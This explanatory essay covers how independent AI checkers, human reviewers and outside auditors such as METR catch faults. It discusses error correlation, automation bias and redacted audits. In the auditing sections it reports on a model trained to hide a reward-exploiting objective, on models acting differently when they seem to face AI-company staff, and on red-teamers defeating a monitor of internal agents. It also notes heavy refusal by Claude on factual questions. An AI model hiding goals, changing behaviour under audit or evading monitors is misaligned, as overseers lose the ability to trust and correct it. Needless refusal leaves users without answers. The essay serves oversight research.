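*Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared, image by image, the mistakes people and neural networks made in recognizing the same pictures, allowing for the overlap expected by chance. Different networks made very similar mistakes, but the overlap between people and networks was little above chance. The gap later narrowed for networks trained on far more images, though it did not close.

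Language models learn from human writing, so their mistakes could be closer to ours. In the tutoring study by Cohn and colleagues, models agreed with each other more than with the two human experts. A stronger model with the maximum time to reason came no closer to the experts' answers. The experts first disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts and resolved their disagreements in about 90 minutes by going back to the transcripts. But their final answers served as ground truth, so the study cannot show how often people and models were wrong about the same excerpts.

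People also share blind spots, although Kohli's figures suggest that a group of annotators is equivalent to more independent checkers than a panel of models is. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. Twenty missed a picture of a gorilla in one scan. Similarly, engineers who are all looking for dosing faults could all miss a fault in the battery alarm.

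Human reviewers also miss many faults. In the railway signalling experiment, trained students who read the code missed 42.6% of the planted faults. Suppose the pump's engineer does no better, and each unsafe program has one fault. The table shows how much her review adds to a single AI checker that misses 10% of unsafe programs.

| Second checker | Misses alone | Error correlation with the first | Both miss |
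|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI checker | 10% | 0.4 | 4.6% |
| Engineer | 42.6% | 0 | 4.3% |
| Engineer | 42.6% | 0.1 | 5.7% |

An engineer is less accurate than an AI checker. Even if her errors are completely independent of the AI's, that barely makes up for her lower accuracy, and a slight correlation cancels the advantage. She is more useful as a third checker. In the earlier example, where one unsafe program in ten has an awkward fault, adding a third AI checker lowers the share of unsafe programs that every checker misses from 4.6% to 3.0%, while adding an independent engineer lowers it to 1.9%. Professional engineers may also do better than students.

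### When the reviewer sees the AI's verdict first

These figures assume that the engineer forms her own opinion. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it enough, can remove most of her independence.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but wrong suggestions still often misled them.

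Training people to use AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those given deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice contained no planted errors. Because only half the cases had bad advice, its effect on those cases was probably about twice the overall gap.

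Automation bias can go unnoticed when a reviewer's overall results improve. Suppose the engineer misses 40% of unsafe pump programs when working alone, and the AI checker misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 4% of unsafe programs get past both. Now suppose she reads the AI's verdict first. When the AI has objected, she examines the problem it flagged and misses only 10% of the unsafe programs. When the AI has wrongly approved, she checks less carefully and misses 80%. Her overall miss rate falls to 17%, so the maker might conclude that AI assistance has made her a better reviewer. But the share that gets past both has doubled to 8%, and the correlation between their errors has risen from 0 to about 0.56.

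People are also more likely to miss faults when faults are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in crowded images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A good AI checker makes faults rare in the programs it approves. In the earlier example, only about 1.2% of the pump programs are unsafe after a single approval, so an engineer who reviews only approved programs will rarely see an unsafe one.

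### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

One remedy is for the engineer to record her verdict before she sees the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with veterinary radiologists. Those who committed to a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more independent of the AI, but also more likely to stick with their own mistakes. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

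People find it hard to combine an AI's opinion with their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average accuracy. The radiologists tended to give the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same scan.

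A fixed rule could spare the pump's engineer from weighing the two. She would write down her objections before reading the AI's. She could then add to her list, but could remove an objection only with evidence, such as a test in which the pump handles ".2" correctly. Any remaining objection would block approval. If the errors in her first reading are independent of the AI's, only 4% of unsafe programs still get past both, and she also benefits from seeing the faults the AI found. The rule requires a full human review of every program, plus time spent on false alarms.

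Showing the engineer specific faults is safer than showing her a verdict, because she can check a fault. *LLM Critics Help Find LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) found that people working with a critique model wrote more complete code reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. A list of faults can still narrow the engineer's attention to the places the AI looked, which is another reason for her to read the program first.

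The maker should also measure how far the engineer defers to the AI's verdicts. It could slip unsafe programs with false AI approvals into her normal work and compare how often she misses them with how often she misses similar programs that have no verdict. Airport security services already do something like this by projecting images of fake weapons onto scans of real bags. This also keeps screeners used to finding something.

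### How much human checking an AI judge can save

The maker may instead want people to measure how reliable an AI system is overall, such as how often a dosing system chooses the right dose. Suppose engineers would have to check 1,000 doses by hand to get a precise enough answer. To save work, the maker could have an AI judge mark a huge number of doses, ask engineers to check a random sample of them, and use the sample to correct the judge's average.

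Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no correction of the judge's scores can reduce the amount of human-checked data needed by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were even smaller.

A simple case shows why. Let r be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. If AI marks are practically free, the number of human checks falls from n to:

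n(1 − r²)

Suppose the dosing system gets 90% of doses right, and the judge marks 90% of doses correctly. If all of the judge's mistakes are false alarms, it approves 80% of doses, all of them correct. The covariance between the judge's marks and the true ones is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.08. Dividing the square of this by the product of the two variances, 0.09 and 0.16, gives a squared correlation of r² = 0.44. If some of the judge's mistakes are instead approvals of wrong doses, r² is lower.

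| The judge's mistakes | r² | Human checks needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 0.44 | 556 |
| Half false alarms, half false acceptances | 0.20 | 802 |
| All false acceptances | 0 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the judge approves every dose. It is still right 90% of the time, because the dosing system is, but its marks contain no information. In the best case, if the system's error rate is q, then r² = (1 − q/(1−q))/2. This approaches one half as the system approaches perfection but never reaches it. (The limit leaves aside a judge that is wrong so consistently that the maker could reverse its marks.)

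This limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. It does not apply to the savings from a more accurate judge, which may be available for tasks where checking is much easier than doing. It also applies only to measuring an average, so an AI judge can still be very useful for finding individual faults.

### Audits that AI systems run

Developers increasingly use AI systems to audit other AI systems. The best test of such auditors is a model with a hidden problem that the testers already know about. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to seek the approval of the systems that score models during training, including by exploiting those systems' flaws, and to conceal this objective. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.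 The team that missed it could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

Anthropic later gave AI agents the same task. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents are cheap enough to run many times, and they have probably improved since. However, one planted objective is too little evidence to estimate a false acceptance rate for either people or agents.

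Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, released in October 2025, automates most of an audit. One model plays the user and invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour, the model being audited responds, and a third model scores the conversation. People then read the conversations with the most worrying scores. In its first trial, the tool examined 14 models using 111 starting instructions. An audit of that size would take too long by hand, but if the scoring model misses bad behaviour in a conversation, a human reviewer will probably never read it. Reading a random sample of the conversations with good scores would show how often this happens.

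The system under audit can also react to its auditor. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, that kept the tasks the same but varied the user's apparent identity. Models tended to be more cautious and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so auditors have lost one way of detecting this recognition.

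### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which reduced false answers but made the models less useful.

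A competitor has its own staff and budget, a reason to find faults, and tests that the developer did not design. But each company knew its own models better, and both warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. Anthropic's part of the exercise also used an automated auditing agent, so one company's AI partly evaluated another's.

The arrangement was voluntary, and competitors that regularly review each other might learn to be lenient. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people think this is unlikely because competition is fierce.

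### What outside evaluators see

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reviews models and safety claims from several of the leading companies. Its access has varied greatly, even with one company, Anthropic, in autumn 2026. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of a report Anthropic had written in August. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

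| Review | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic, plus a few tests during ten business days of access | Could review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal report alone | Could redact or veto it, but redacted nothing |
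| Research speed, November | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

In the first two reviews, the reviewers work mainly from the developer's documents, like the regulator's engineer who relies mainly on the maker's. An expert can find bad reasoning that way. In May 2026, for example, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small, vaguely worded staff survey. But reviewers who work this way can easily miss what the documents leave out, as the reviewers of Ariane 5 did.

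Attacking the safeguards directly is a stronger test. An employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

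### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

Part of the evidence was a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, it had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous about the main conclusion. The team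 also did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

A doubling matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She read the public version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

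Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

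METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

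This is a good example of what human reviewers can contribute. The understatement came from wording that was defensible on its own but misleading when compared with the private text. A language model given both versions could also have spotted the difference. METR found it because Anthropic let it read the private report, and the public learned of it when METR used its freedom to publish its conclusion.

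### What Anthropic redacted

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR could say where it had relied on redacted evidence and list the general types. It still thought that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

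Readers of the public version are therefore in a similar position to the FAA engineers who received a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis. They have the valuable opinion of well-informed outsiders but cannot check most of the basis for it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers need this analysis to judge whether progress will speed up further.

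A parliamentary committee in Britain has tried to get the full version. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess" (White, 2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that the reasons for not publishing commercial secrets do not justify withholding them from the committee (Byrne, 2026). A confidential reading would show whether a second group draws the same conclusions from the evidence, though the public still could not check it.

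METR had more financial independence than control over the evidence. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of AI models and used them mostly for data analysis, so even this human-led assessment relied partly on AI. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions.

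### The plan for outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal controls and outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards for the audits are settled.

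The accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from formal qualifications, but the gap is real because a company could choose an auditor, limit the work to safe topics and publish the favourable result.

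The simplest dispute is over who pays the auditors. An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it. METR says it takes no funding from frontier laboratories, and in August it reported about $71 million in new commitments from other funders. But philanthropy is unlikely to pay for regular audits of a whole industry. Companies could instead pay into a common fund that a regulator uses to pay auditors it assigns, so they would fund the audits without choosing the auditors.

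Choosing auditors is harder because few people have the skills. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives see existing safety groups, including METR, as too close to the leading companies. One lead investigator of an OpenAI security incident is married to a researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended. AI researchers reply that their field has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating the models. Firms from outside the field would have fewer such ties, but they might need to rely more on the audited company's explanations or AI systems.

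Auditors and companies also disagree about access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Krywko quotes two sceptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents can be useless. But he fears that auditors who share an office with the staff will become their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

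Both concerns are reasonable, but addressing one can make the other worse. METR could not have done its November assessment without talking to staff, and the job offer shows how quickly such contact can create a conflict of interest. Rotating auditors between companies and barring them from joining a company soon after auditing it would reduce the risk without cutting off access.

A badly designed scheme could be worse than none if it gives companies a certificate they can use to deflect scrutiny. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

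### Whether people can keep pace

The main objection to relying on human review is that AI systems produce far more than people can read. Claude, for example, produced 180 million lines of proofs about software libraries. Reviews of the systems themselves are also slow. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in November, nearly four months later. By then the company was, by its own estimate, moving twice as fast as before. Chiodo adds that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and these experts can earn far more by building models.

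When AI checkers have approved a large number of pump programs, engineers can examine a random sample instead of reading them all. If they find no unsafe program among 299, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the approved programs are unsafe, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The same sample size works whether the AI checkers have approved ten thousand programs or ten million. The result also covers faults that nobody thought to plant in a test.

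The engineers' own mistakes increase the sample size needed. If they miss 42.6% of unsafe programs, they would need to review 521 programs and find none unsafe. Sampling is impractical for very rare dangers, because showing that fewer than one approval in ten million is unsafe would take about 30 million perfect reviews. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says in Krywko's article that sampling a model's everyday interactions also doesn't help anyone anticipate new kinds of failure.

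People can do more about rare dangers by writing and questioning specifications. They can read the short statement that a long machine-checked proof establishes, and they can thoroughly examine a simple protection such as the pump's cutoff.

The remaining human time is best spent on the AI checkers. Engineers should test them with planted faults and review programs on which the checkers disagree. They should also review a random sample of the programs that every checker approved, because a blind spot shared by all the checkers produces no disagreement.
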